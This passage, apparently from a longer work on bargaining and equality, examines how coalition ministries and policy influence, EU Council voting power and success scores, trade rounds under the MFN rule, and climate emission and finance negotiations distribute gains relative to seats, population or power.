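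The model predicts that ministries will be divided mostly in proportion to seats, with a small bonus for small parties. It also predicts more proportional division where elections centre on individual candidates, and Cox found support for this. The model calculates a party's share of ministries as a weighted average of its seat share and an equal split among the parties. When Bormann and colleagues fitted it to the 14 West European countries, seat share had about three quarters of the weight and the equal split had one quarter. For parties with 60/30/10 per cent of the seats, those weights give 53/31/16 per cent of the ministries, almost the same as the division implied by the log-ratio slope of 0.71.

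Bormann and colleagues then looked for any remaining advantage for the prime minister's party. They found none in post-war Western Europe, so Cox's model works well there, but they found an advantage of about 8 points in the other post-war democracies and 13 points in interwar Europe. Factions may explain why large parties get more than small ones, but not why prime ministers' parties do so well in most places outside post-war Western Europe. The remaining explanations have a similar problem. Long policy negotiations, watchful supporters and pre-election deals are not unique to Western Europe after 1945, and none of them obviously explains why the same countries divided ministries so differently between the wars.

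### Whether policy follows seats

Parties want ministries partly for the status and partly to change policy. Many researchers have assumed that a coalition's policy is an average of its parties' positions, weighted by their seats. The evidence for this was mostly a correlation between that average and the policies governments announced. But a correlation could appear even if every party had equal weight, because the weighted and unweighted averages are often similar.

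Albarello (2023), in *Coalition policy in multiparty governments*, tested the assumption directly by comparing party manifestos with the joint programmes that coalitions announced, using the same left-right scale for both. His model gives each party a weight proportional to its seats raised to some power. As with ministries, a power of 1 makes influence proportional to seats, and a power of 0 gives every party the same influence.

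Suppose the parties with 60, 30 and 10 percent of the coalition's seats stand at 20, 50 and 80 on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right). If influence follows seats, the government's position will be

0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 80 = 35.

If each party has equal influence, the government's position will be 50, and the smallest party will have moved it far to the right.

Albarello rejected proportional influence, and his results were consistent with equal influence for each party. He also found moderate evidence that formateurs and parties closer to the middle of parliament had more influence. These results are mainly about governments' stated intentions, although he repeated the analysis with pledges they had carried out.

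Ministries and policy therefore seem to follow different kinds of equality. If the three parties have equal influence on policy, the smallest has a third of the influence with a tenth of the coalition's voters, so it scores 3.3 on the yardstick, while the largest scores 0.56. A supporter of the smallest party then has six times as much influence on policy as a supporter of the largest, compared with 1.7 times as many ministries. Counting only ministries would make the coalition look much closer to per-person equality than it is.

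One reason may be that each party can threaten to leave. If a majority requires all three, the smallest can bring down the government as easily as the largest. But this can't be the whole explanation, because parties could make the same threat over ministries, which they mostly divide in proportion to seats.

### Voters whose parties stay outside

All of these slopes describe the division among parties in the cabinet. Parties outside it receive no ministries. Suppose the three coalition parties have 36, 18 and 6 of the 100 seats in parliament, or 60, 30 and 10 percent of the coalition's total, and opposition parties have the other 40. If each party's share of seats matches its share of votes, the yardstick for the whole electorate is as follows.

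| Party | Share of voters | Share of ministries | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coalition party | 36% | 53% | 1.5 |
| Middle coalition party | 18% | 32% | 1.8 |
| Smallest coalition party | 6% | 15% | 2.5 |
| Opposition | 40% | 0% | 0 |

Most of the inequality in the table comes from which parties are in the coalition. The smallest party gets 15 percent of the ministries for its 6 seats, while an opposition party with 30 seats would get none. If Gamson's Law applied to the whole parliament, the opposition would run about two fifths of the ministries. Real coalitions resemble the majority votes in the laboratory in this respect.

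The excluded voters can even be the majority. In Bormann and colleagues' data on the 14 West European countries, about a fifth of the entries for coalition parties come from minority governments, whose parties together hold no more than half of the seats. Such governments survive because enough of the other parties tolerate them. Albarello found no evidence that supporting parties without ministries or opposition parties influenced the government's position. His method could miss a concession on a single law, because it places the government's whole programme at one point on a left-right scale.

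Real coalitions are often larger or smaller than the smallest possible majority, as Cutler and colleagues note. This is another sign that leaders care about more than the number of ministries. If they cared only about that number, Gamson's Law would give them a reason to exclude as many people as they can, because when ministries follow seats, a party gets the largest share by joining the coalition with the smallest possible majority.

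Opposition parties may enter government after the next election, so the yardstick would look less extreme when averaged over several decades. But a party doesn't enter government merely because its turn has come or because it has many voters. In the parliament with 43, 35, 8, 8 and 6 seats, the largest party can govern with one of the 8-seat parties, and the 35 percent of voters who chose the second-largest party then have no ministers.

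## Who gets their way in European Union lawmaking

For many disputed European Union laws, researchers have a record of both what each government wanted and what the law finally contained. Researchers who study cabinets know how many ministries each party got, but they usually have to infer what the parties wanted from their manifestos. The member states also differ in size. Germany has about 155 times as many people as Malta, yet the two regularly negotiate under the same rules. If power decides the results, large states should get laws closer to what they wanted than small states do.

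Most EU laws begin as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Ministers from each government then negotiate over it in the Council of Ministers. Depending on the subject, the elected European Parliament either has to agree or only gives an opinion.

### How researchers measure success

The main source is the Decision-Making in the European Union (DEU) dataset. According to Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010), in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, researchers built the first version from 66 proposals that the Council discussed in 1999 and 2000, leaving out purely technical ones. They interviewed more than 150 experts, mostly officials who had followed the talks from inside, for an average of 100 minutes each. The experts identified 162 disputed issues. For each issue, they put the two most extreme positions at 0 and 100, placed everyone else between them, and rated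 from 0 to 100 how much each government cared about it. A later version covers 331 issues in 125 proposals from 1999 to 2009.

Kirpsza (2021), in *A colossus with feet of clay?*, illustrates the method with a dispute over when to open national postal services to competition. Position 100 meant opening them all by 2009, and position 0 meant some unspecified date after 2010. The law set a deadline of the end of 2010 but let some countries wait two more years, which the experts placed at 60. A government's score is

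distance between its position and the outcome × how much it cared / 100,

so a low score means success.

| Government | Position | How much it cared | Distance from outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 100 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Italy | 0 | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| Germany | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| France | 0 | 90 | 60 | 54 |

France and Italy wanted the same thing and got the same law, but Italy scores better because it cared less. This is reasonable if the score is meant to measure disappointment, but it also makes a government that cares strongly about every issue look like a poor negotiator.

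The distances are partly guesswork. On 109 of the original 162 issues, the experts could rank the positions but had to judge how far apart they were. On another 33, there were only two positions, so each government either won or lost completely.

### Whether large states do better

By these measures, large member states mostly don't get their way. Kirpsza expected Germany to do best because it has the most votes, the largest economy and the best network of contacts among negotiators. But on the 1999–2009 issues its average score was 23.2, compared with 19.9 for the other member states, where a higher score means less success. Only France and the Commission did worse. Italy, Spain and Poland were also near the bottom, and the United Kingdom was the only large state that did well.

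Part of Germany's result probably comes from the formula. Germany cared more than any other state, averaging 65 out of 100. If the others had averaged about 56, and Germany and the others had all been about 36 points from the outcome on average, the scores would have been roughly what Kirpsza found. The difference is also small, and was only weakly significant in one of his two tests.

Voting records are no better as a measure, because governments often vote for a law they dislike to avoid publicizing a defeat at home. Between December 2009 and July 2019, Germany voted against or abstained in 55 of 1,146 votes, more often than any state except the United Kingdom and Austria. France did so least often, although it had the worst score of any government in the earlier period.

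Other researchers using such data have also found little advantage for large states. Golub, in *How the European Union does not work*, tested whether large states beat small ones and whether all states do equally well over time. According to a London School of Economics summary of his results, LSE (2013), France did not beat smaller states even on agriculture, nor did Germany on the internal market. Cross (2013), in *Everyone's a winner (almost)*, found more winners than losers. According to his own summary for LSE (2013), governments that intervened more often in the talks ended up further from what they wanted. He reads interventions as a sign that talks are going badly for a government, so the link doesn't show that speaking up is a mistake.

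The eurozone crisis should have been a hard case for this view, since many people thought Germany dictated the reforms. Lundgren, Bailer and colleagues (2019), in *Bargaining success in the reform of the Eurozone*, studied 39 disputed issues from 2010 to 2015. They scored success from 0 to 100, this time with 100 as the best score and no adjustment for how much governments cared. The average was 60.8, and nearly every country scored between 55 and 75. Germany, France and Italy were among the five least successful.

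Governments with large economies did not score higher, but those with moderate views did. A government 20 points from the average government position could expect to score about 6 points lower than one at the average. Agreeing with the Commission added about 38 points to a government's score. Both effects were stronger when a majority could pass the law, because the other governments could then pass it without winning over one with extreme views.

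Governments that lost on one issue also won on others. Germany, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic and Slovakia opposed the loan guarantees behind the first rescue fund and lost. But Germany, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic got their way against France and Italy on whether the International Monetary Fund should take part in rescues. If governments routinely give way on one issue to win on another, their average scores will be similar even when individual decisions are very one-sided.

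Kirpsza studied 20 eurozone issues, excluding treaties and other agreements made outside the normal procedure for laws. Germany was the least successful of the 28 states on these issues, whether or not he adjusted for how much governments cared about each one. Its average distance from the outcome was 51.5, equivalent to a success score of 48.5 on Lundgren and colleagues' scale. In their study, Germany scored roughly 55 or better on a wider set of issues, so it may have done better on treaties, where it had a veto.

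Using the same data, however, Finke and Bailer find in *Crisis Bargaining in the European Union* that market pressure weakened the debtor countries' bargaining position at the height of the crisis. Bargaining models would predict this, because a government that can no longer borrow has a terrible fallback if talks fail.

### Success without influence

A government can have more influence than any other and still have the worst score. Suppose three governments want 100, 30 and 10 on some issue, and their weights in the decision are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the outcome is the weighted average of their positions, it will be

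0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 52.

The distances are then 48, 22 and 42. Equal weights would have given an outcome of 46.7, so the first government has moved the outcome about 5 points toward its own position and is still the least satisfied.

Something like this seems to have happened in the eurozone talks. Lundgren and colleagues also estimated how far each state moved outcomes away from a simple forecast based on everyone's positions. By that measure, Germany was the most influential state, although it was also among the states that gave up the most.

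Conversely, a government may get the result it wanted without having influenced it, because the others may have compromised on that position anyway. *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making* (Görlach and Motz, 2023) therefore measures how much the result would change if a party wanted something else.

They applied this to the EU's institutions, using decisions from 2009 to 2019. The Parliament had more power than either the Commission or the Council alone, but much less than the two combined. The Commission and the Council tended to be happier with existing law than the Parliament was, so their vetoes were more useful to them. DEU success scores leave out this advantage because they measure how far the outcome is from a government's ideal rather than how much the government gained over the fallback. Lundgren and colleagues defend this choice by pointing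 out that for most eurozone issues nobody could say what would have happened without a deal.

Germany's fallback may have been worse than its wealth suggests. Lundgren and colleagues cite Kenneth Dyson's argument that other governments could exploit Germany's lack of a credible way out of the euro.

Governments may also exaggerate what they want. If the first government in the example really wanted 60 but asked for 100 to pull the others towards it, the outcome was 8 away from what it wanted, not 48. Kirpsza thinks Germany may have done this. Lundgren and colleagues doubt that it happens much, because EU governments negotiate so often that they know each other's real interests.

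The scores also leave out issues that powerful states kept off the agenda. During the crisis, German resistance prevented negotiations on eurobonds, a form of shared European borrowing, and France and Germany helped to shut down discussion of a Greek exit from the euro. The scores count neither as a German success. Lundgren and colleagues think such cases were exceptions, since Germany failed to keep the rescue of Greece off the agenda.

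### Which kind of power predicts the outcome

Schneider and colleagues tested how well different bargaining models predicted the 162 outcomes in the first DEU data. They used four versions of the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. One gave every government equal weight, and another weighted them by voting power. A third favoured governments with demanding parliaments at home. The fourth treated governments that cared more as weaker, because it assumed they were more impatient for a deal. For comparison, they also tested the prediction that the outcome would be the median position.

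| Prediction | Average error (points) | Exactly right | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median position | 27.2 | 33% | 39% |
| Nash, equal weights | 21.0 | 20% | 43% |
| Nash, weighted by voting power | 25.5 | 36% | 46% |
| Nash, domestic constraints | 22.9 | 18% | 39% |
| Nash, how much governments cared | 19.5 | 19% | 45% |

The model based on how much governments cared had the smallest average error, followed by the model with equal weights. But the model based on voting power was exactly right almost twice as often as either. If half the governments want 0 and half want 100, for example, a model that predicts a compromise at 50 can't be wrong by more than 50 points, while one that picks the stronger camp could be exactly right or wrong by 100. Schneider and colleagues found that the voting power model predicted badly on polarised issues and well when positions were more evenly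 spread.

They conclude that states with more votes did no better on average, but that votes mattered in many individual decisions. Their most accurate model also uses voting power to estimate who would make the first proposal. But all the models leave out one of the main ways power could make a difference, because none contains real fallbacks. Each government's fallback is instead what it could expect if the outcome were random and everyone were equally likely to be lucky.

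Even where equal weights predict well, they apply to governments, so a citizen of Luxembourg would count for more than a hundred times as much as a citizen of Germany.

### Equal vetoes in the European Council

The heads of government meet separately in the European Council, which sets the EU's direction and handles disputes that ministers can't settle. It normally decides by unanimity, so Malta has the same veto as Germany. *Bargaining Power in the European Council* (Tallberg, 2007) draws on interviews with 33 people who knew these closed meetings well, including 13 current or former heads of government and foreign ministers.

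They largely agreed that a country's size mattered most. One prime minister said that "Luxembourg can issue a veto once in a decade, and Britain once per week." Göran Persson, who led Sweden for ten years, said the prime minister of a country with five to ten million people couldn't take up a fifth of the discussion. Leaders of large states could speak several times on the same issue or introduce a new proposal without warning. When France, Germany and the United Kingdom agreed, other countries found it extremely hard to move the result far from the position those three shared.

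Larger countries didn't always have more influence. Italy had less than the size of its economy would suggest, which people attribute to its unstable governments. Luxembourg was unusually influential on financial services because it cared a great deal about them and was happy with the existing rules, which it could keep by vetoing changes.

These are people's impressions, and Tallberg notes that politicians may misremember or slant their answers. Someone who hears the French president speak four times may also overestimate how much the speeches changed. But small states acted on the same belief in the talks on the EU's 2004 constitutional treaty. They fought the plan for a longer-term president of the European Council because they expected the post to strengthen that body at the expense of institutions that protected them.

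Tallberg's findings and the DEU scores can both be right. The European Council gives guidelines to the Council of Ministers, so large states may already have narrowed the choices before anyone records the ministers' positions. Large states that take the opposing extreme positions in a debate will also have low scores, even though they have a lot of influence over the outcome.

### Voting power per state and per citizen

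The Council of Ministers takes many decisions by *qualified majority*. A proposal passes if at least 55 percent of the member states, currently 15 of 27, support it and those states contain at least 65 percent of the EU's population. It takes at least four states to block a proposal.

Researchers often measure voting power with the *Shapley–Shubik index*. If countries join a proposal's supporters one at a time, in random order, a country's index is the proportion of orders in which its arrival turns a losing group into a winning one. If the council of the three countries sharing a power grid (A, B and C, with 90, 9 and 1 million people) used the EU's two thresholds, A would need one other state to win, and B and C couldn't win without A. A's arrival would be decisive in four of the six possible orders, and B's and C's in one each. A would therefore have 67 percent of the power and B and C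 would have 17 percent each, whereas A had all of it under a simple majority of the population.

Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*, calculated the index for all 27 states. The yardstick in the last column is each state's share of the power divided by its share of the population.

| State | Share of population | Share of voting power | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
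| Germany | 18.59% | 17.87% | 0.96 |
| France | 15.16% | 13.60% | 0.90 |
| Poland | 8.41% | 6.84% | 0.81 |
| Netherlands | 3.96% | 3.61% | 0.91 |
| Belgium | 2.60% | 2.62% | 1.0 |
| Ireland | 1.13% | 1.56% | 1.4 |
| Luxembourg | 0.14% | 0.85% | 6.1 |
| Malta | 0.12% | 0.83% | 6.9 |

Germany has more than 21 times Malta's power, but a Maltese citizen has about 7 times as much power as a German and 8.5 times as much as a Pole. The 20 states whose share of power exceeds their share of the population have about a quarter of the people and a third of the power. This distribution is still much closer to per-person equality than one vote per state, under which Malta's share of power would be about 31 times its share of the population and Germany's would be 0.2 times.

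Whether power should be proportional to population depends on how one thinks citizens influence their own governments. Petróczy and Csató use a model in which it should be. Lionel Penrose, who devised an early power index in 1946, thought this would give large nations too much power. Under the benchmark named after him, power is proportional to the square root of population, so Germany should have about 12 times Malta's power, and by that standard it already has too much. The index also doesn't account for what governments want, so it can't show that some of them usually vote together, or that a government with extreme views rarely casts the deciding vote.

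Any change to the thresholds would cost some states power. Petróczy and Csató tried 300 combinations and found that every rule that would make decisions easier to reach than they are now would reduce the power of either most states or the states where most people live. In 2023, a Franco-German working group proposed raising the threshold for states to 60 percent and lowering the one for population to 60 percent. This would have greatly reduced the advantage of large states, including France and Germany. But the group hadn't calculated the effect on voting power, so the proposal isn't good evidence that it was acting on principle. Ehin (2025) argues in *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council* that meaningful reform would require large states to offer the smaller ones something in return.

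Voting power also seems to affect how the EU budget is divided. Petróczy and Csató cite a 2004 study by Heikki Kauppi and Mika Widgrén in which power politics could explain as much as 90 percent of the member states' budget shares. They also cite work from 2016 that suggests a smaller but still significant role. Some link would appear even if voting power had no effect on the budget, because countries with more people have more votes and also more farmers and poor regions that qualify for payments. If governments divided the budget strictly by current voting power, Malta's citizens would get 6.9 times as much as they would if it were divided by population. This would favour small states far more than the success scores alone suggest.

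### Governments and the people they represent

Similar success scores for all governments would not mean that lawmakers had weighted all citizens equally. If they had, outcomes should usually be closer to what large countries want, because more people live there. On postal services, the average position of the 27 governments was about 33. Weighting them by their populations at the time raises it to about 47, mainly because Germany, the United Kingdom and Spain all wanted early competition. The actual outcome was 60, which was further in their direction than either average and exactly what the European Parliament wanted. The large states that wanted competition therefore did well by either standard, even though Germany's score of 40 makes it look like one of the losers.

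A government's position may also differ from what its citizens want. It may reflect only the views of the parties in the cabinet, and DEU records only one position per country. When a German government loses in the Council, many Germans who voted for the opposition may be pleased.

Some laws mainly affect people whom no government represents. The EU's Return Directive set minimum rights for foreigners staying illegally and awaiting deportation. Germany strongly opposed such rights and took position 0, but the average government was at about 59 and the final law was at 70. The law gave these people basic services such as housing and emergency health care. DEU gives Germany a score of 63 on this issue but has no scores for the people facing deportation, so researchers can't use it to find out how often outsiders do this well.

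## Trade and climate negotiations

World trade and climate talks both run by consensus, so a decision passes if no government present formally objects. Nearly every country therefore has a veto, as Malta and Germany each do in the European Council. This rule formally treats each party equally, but the value of a veto depends on what happens after a government uses it, and large economies can sometimes make that outcome worse for everyone else.

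### Consensus at the end of the Uruguay Round

From 1947, governments cut tariffs in negotiating rounds under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The eighth, the Uruguay Round, ran from 1986 to 1994 and led to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules also cover services and intellectual property.

Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, argues that governments have bargained in two ways under the same consensus rule. In law-based bargaining, they rely on their equal rights under the rules, and the results leave everyone better off by roughly similar amounts. In power-based bargaining, they use advantages from outside the rules, and some countries may even end up worse off than before. Steinberg finds that governments launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining but closed them through power-based bargaining, and the binding obligations come at the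 close.

The main device in the Uruguay Round was the "single undertaking", which combined all the agreements into one package. SUNS (1990), a bulletin on trade talks for readers in developing countries, reported that the United States and the European Economic Community planned to include everything from tariff cuts to services and intellectual property. A country that wanted better access to their markets would have to accept the rest. It couldn't keep the old arrangement either, because the two largest markets left the original GATT when they joined the WTO, which ended their obligations to countries that remained in it.

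Suppose that trading under the old GATT is worth 10 units a year to a developing country and the new package is worth 8, because the country loses more from the new patent rules than it gains from lower tariffs. If it can keep the old GATT by rejecting the package, it should use its veto. But if the largest markets are leaving the old GATT, rejecting the package might leave the country with only 3. Accepting is then worth 5 units more than rejecting, so the country joins the consensus instead of using its veto, even though it ends up 2 units worse off than before the talks.

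SUNS (1993) described bitterness among developing countries at the final session. They felt that the two major powers had kept everyone waiting until the last 48 hours, held no real talks with them on market access and then practically forced their own accords on the others. Most still spoke well of the outcome, partly because they believed the new rules and dispute settlement system would give them some protection from unilateral action by those powers.

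A United Nations document on the results lists more specific complaints. Tariffs on some of developing countries' main exports, such as textiles and footwear, had fallen much less than tariffs in general. The poorest countries had also lost part of their advantage from special low tariffs, and they could face higher prices for imported food. To tell who lost overall, we would also need to know what each country would have had without the agreement.

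### Offers in the tariff archives

The WTO has released the offers that countries made in the early GATT rounds, whereas historians of most negotiations have to work back from the final text and the participants' memories. *Multilateral Trade Bargaining* (Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu, 2015) uses these offers to reconstruct the talks that the United States held with other countries at Torquay, England, in 1950 and 1951.

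Governments at Torquay negotiated in pairs. The 37 parties could form 666 pairs, and 588 of them opened talks. The United States negotiated with 24 of its 36 potential partners and reached agreement with 15. In one case, it asked five countries to lower their tariffs on a type of lawn mower. Peru and Sweden offered what it wanted. Canada offered less, as did New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which both later withdrew.

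Governments haggled surprisingly little. Once a government had offered a tariff cut, it hardly ever changed the size of the cut, though it might drop the product from the deal or add another. Of the products on which the United States made offers during the round, 99.5 percent were in its opening set, which President Truman had approved two days before the conference began.

Bagwell and colleagues offer an explanation based on two GATT principles. Under *reciprocity*, a country's exports should grow by as much as its imports. Under the *most-favoured-nation* (MFN) rule, a country must charge the same tariff on a product whichever member it comes from. If governments follow reciprocity strictly, they exchange market access one for one and can disagree only about how much to exchange. The government that wants less trade can hold the deal to that amount. Neither government gains by exaggerating,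 because an exaggerated demand can only move the deal away from what that government really wants.

The published version, *Multilateral Trade Bargaining* (2020), concludes that the Torquay records suggest a lack of strategic behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments press every advantage. However, Torquay dealt only with tariffs, and Steinberg's argument is about whole rounds and how they close.

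Two sides can also exchange equal amounts of trade without cutting tariffs by equal percentages. On the products where they reached agreement, the United States cut its tariffs by an average of 32 percent and its partners cut theirs by about 11 percent. This gap does not show that the Americans negotiated badly, because a small cut on a product that a country imports in bulk can be worth more than a large cut on one it rarely buys, and the partners' cuts covered more products (1,505 against 1,260). The archive records each offer exactly but not what it was worth to either side.

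Power could affect who took part. Under a GATT custom called the principal supplier rule, an importing country negotiated over each product mainly with its largest supplier. For about 79 percent of the products on which the United States made offers, at least one of the two largest suppliers at Torquay received an offer. A country that was not a main supplier to any other country had little to bargain with. Burma, Ceylon and Liberia were among the 12 parties that had no talks with the United States.

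Countries could still benefit from deals between other countries. When talks between the United States and the United Kingdom broke down partway through the round, other countries began to withdraw offers they had made to the United States. They had apparently been counting on the lower American tariffs that a deal with the British would have brought them. The United States, in turn, became more likely to offer another country tariff cuts on the products covered by the failed talks.

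### How equal treatment of trading partners spreads the gains

*Quantitative Analysis of Multiparty Tariff Negotiations* (Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu, 2021) simulates the Uruguay Round without the MFN rule to find out how much the rule matters. Its model divides the world into six large economies and five regions, and uses 1990 trade data to estimate how any set of tariffs would affect each one's real income.

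In the model, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Australia bargain in pairs. Canada and the five regions are affected by the deals but do not bargain. Each pair chooses the tariffs that maximise the asymmetric Nash product described earlier, taking the other pairs' deals as given. If a pair fails to agree, it keeps the tariffs it had when the round began. Bagwell and colleagues then looked for the bargaining weights that best reproduced the average tariff cuts countries made.

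The table gives the estimated percentage change in real income. "Equal weights" means each country in every pair has a weight of one half.

| Country or region | MFN, estimated weights | MFN, equal weights | No MFN, estimated weights | No MFN, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.13 | 0.11 |
| European Union | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Japan | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.32 | −0.24 |
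| South Korea | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Australia | 0.06 | 0.07 | −1.71 | 0.18 |
| Canada | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.49 | −0.59 |
| Rest of Asia | 0.15 | 0.17 | −0.37 | −0.33 |
| World | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.02 | −0.07 |

With the MFN rule and the estimated weights, everyone gains, including the four regions not shown. Without the rule, all five regions lose. This is because a tariff cut open to all members also helps countries outside the deal. When the United States cuts the tariffs it is negotiating with the European Union by enough to lower its own welfare by 1 unit, the European Union gains 0.59 and countries outside the deal gain 0.98. If the cut applies only to European goods, the European Union gains 0.76 and the outsiders lose 0.44, because their exporters lose business to European ones. Unlike the people downwind of the power grid, outsiders benefit under the MFN rule without giving anything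 in return.

The MFN rule also limits how much a strong negotiator gains from its bargaining power. Changing from equal weights to the estimated ones raises the gain of Japan, which has the highest estimated weight, by 0.04 percentage points with the rule and by 0.56 points without it. The same change lowers Australia's gain by 0.01 points with the rule and by 1.89 points without it. A rule about equal treatment of products can therefore make outcomes depend less on power without changing anyone's bargaining weight.

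Under the rule, countries can wait for others' tariff cuts, so they have less reason to offer their own. In the model, the round achieved only about a fifth of the income gain that was possible from the tariffs under negotiation. But abandoning the rule could still leave a country worse off, even though each country would gain or at least break even from its own special deals alone. Australia's own deals would raise its income by 0.08 percent, but the deals that other countries then make with each other would turn this into a loss of about 1.7 percent.

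The individual weights are much less reliable than the comparison between the two rules. The estimated weight of the United States against the European Union is 0.01, which would make the United States almost powerless, but the standard error is 0.47. Low weights in the model come largely from deep tariff cuts, and the model leaves out agriculture, services and intellectual property. If American negotiators accepted deeper tariff cuts in exchange for stronger patents, the model would underestimate their bargaining power. These omissions also mean that the finding that every region gained doesn't refute the developing countries' complaints, many of which were about the parts of the package left out.

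Even within tariffs, where everyone gained, the gains were far from equal. Canada and the five regions had about 85 percent of the people but got about 35 percent of the increase in world income. They score 0.42 on the yardstick, while the five negotiating economies score 4.2. Gains per person were therefore about ten times as large in the economies that negotiated as in those that didn't.

### The American tariff deals of 2025

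In April 2025, the United States moved away from the MFN rule. President Trump announced separate tariffs for dozens of trading partners. His administration had calculated them mostly from the American trade deficit with each partner. He then suspended most of the higher rates and invited governments to negotiate one at a time.

By the end of July, the European Union and Japan had accepted a tariff of 15 percent on most of their exports. The European Union also promised to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods, and Japan promised to arrange 550 billion dollars of investment in the United States. Most of their exports had faced much lower tariffs before 2025, so both were worse off than the year before. But Trump had threatened the European Union with 30 percent and Japan with 25 percent. As in the Uruguay Round, the stronger side first worsened what the others would get without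 a deal, then offered them something better than that.

China was one of the few governments that could do enough damage to be worth placating. It answered with high tariffs and restrictions on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. In May both countries agreed to lower their new tariffs, the United States from 145 percent to 30 percent and China from 125 percent to 10 percent.

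The tariff threat later weakened somewhat. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the country-by-country tariffs did not authorise them. The administration first replaced them with a temporary tariff on most countries under a different law, which limits such a tariff to 150 days unless Congress extends it. Partners that had made concessions to escape the original tariffs now had a better fallback than when they signed, but reopening a deal was still risky because a president can impose tariffs under several other laws.

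These deals don't test the model's forecast for a world without the MFN rule, because in the model countries cut tariffs selectively for their partners, whereas in 2025 the United States raised them for almost everyone and then reduced some of the increases. The deals do illustrate how much a small country loses when it must negotiate alone with a large one instead of receiving the tariff the large one has granted to others.

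### Equal emission rights as a bargaining position

In climate talks, some governments and campaigners have proposed per-person equality outright. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi objected to a widely used ranking of polluters by the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation. Oceans and forests absorb part of the world's emissions each year. The ranking in effect credited each country with a share of this absorption in proportion to its emissions, so the largest polluters got the largest allowance. Agarwal and Narain argued that the atmosphere and oceans belong to everyone and that the allowance should be divided by population. On that basis, India was well within its share. They proposed letting countries sell their unused allowances to those that emitted too much.

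The Global Commons Institute, a small group in London led by Aubrey Meyer, turned the idea into a timetable called *Contraction and Convergence*. Governments would agree on a shrinking limit for total emissions and a date by which each country's share of that limit would equal its share of the world's population. Until then, each country's share would move gradually from its current level to its population share.

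For example, a northern region might have 1 billion people and a southern one 4 billion, and each might emit 20 billion tonnes a year. The two want to halve their total emissions from 40 billion tonnes to 20 billion.

| | North, tonnes per person | South, tonnes per person | Yardstick for North | Yardstick for South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| Each region cuts by half | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
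| Convergence, halfway there | 10.5 | 4.9 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| Convergence, complete | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Equal percentage cuts preserve the original inequality in emissions, even though they sound fair. Convergence eventually gives everyone equal emissions per person, but during the transition the North still gets about 37 percent of all emissions with 20 percent of the population. The later the convergence date, the longer the North keeps this advantage. Countries can therefore agree on the principle of equality and still bargain over nearly everything that matters, including whether to count emissions from before the talks began.

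The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was much closer to the second row. It set each industrialised country's target as a percentage of its 1990 emissions and set none for developing countries. The targets for 2008 to 2012 included cuts of 8 percent for the European Union, 7 percent for the United States and 6 percent for Japan, while Australia could increase its emissions by 8 percent and Iceland by 10. No single formula produces these numbers. They look like ad hoc weighting that started from past emissions and made concessions to governments that pleaded special circumstances. Before the conference, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound industrialised countries but not developing ones, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

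The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not set each country's share of the effort. Governments have to submit pledges, but each decides for itself what to pledge. Nearly every country could join because none had to accept an allocation worse than its fallback. But the pledges need not be enough to meet the agreed temperature goal, or follow any rule about who should do more.

Equal emission rights per person would have cost rich countries far more than refusing a treaty. If the North in the example had rights to 4 billion tonnes and still emitted 10 billion, it would have to buy rights to the other 6 billion from the South, which at 40 dollars a tonne would cost 240 billion dollars a year. The South could offer lower emissions in return, but if the North refused a treaty, the South couldn't stop it from emitting.

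The principle also appeals to different countries as their circumstances change. Equal rights would have suited China in 1991, when its emissions per person were low, but those emissions have since overtaken the European Union's. India's emissions per person are still low, so its government has more reason to keep citing them.

Andreas Lange, Andreas Löschel, Carsten Vogt and Andreas Ziegler surveyed people involved in climate policy around the world for *On the self-interested use of equity in international climate negotiations* (2010). They asked how strongly countries and regions supported principles such as equal emissions per person, equal percentage cuts and making the polluter pay. Respondents generally thought that regions favoured the principles that were cheaper for them, as one would expect from the power-grid example, where each delegation had a fair-sounding rule that favoured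 it. However, the survey measured what people in the field believed about countries' positions, and respondents who assumed that everyone was self-interested would have given the same answers whether or not it was true. Even if countries are self-interested, a principle that suits one of them can also be right.

### Bargaining over climate finance

Developing countries have mostly had to ask for money instead of selling emission rights. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide and mobilise 100 billion dollars a year by 2020, a target they reached two years late. Countries had to agree on a new target at COP29, the annual UN climate conference, in Baku in November 2024.

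Developing countries asked for 1.3 trillion dollars a year. Rich countries offered 250 billion late in the conference and settled on at least 300 billion a year by 2035. The old goal was 100 billion, so developing countries got about a sixth of the increase they had asked for. Even that may overstate their gain, because the 300 billion can include private investment and loans, while many of them had wanted mostly public money on easy terms. The decision also mentions 1.3 trillion, but only as an amount that "all actors" should work towards, so no government owes any part of it.

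The ending resembled the close of the Uruguay Round. The conference president declared the decision adopted before India's delegate could speak. She then objected strongly to both the amount and the procedure, but the decision stood. Under a consensus rule, the outcome can depend heavily on whether the chair notices a delegate asking to speak, and a delegation that wants to overturn a decision afterwards has to be willing to let the conference fail. The countries that need the money most are better off with 300 billion than with nothing new.

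At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, the poorest countries wanted funding for adaptation, such as flood defences, to triple by 2030, but the final decision calls for efforts to at least triple it by 2035. The United States, which had helped negotiate the Baku goal, left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. COP31 takes place in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, with Australia presiding over the negotiations.

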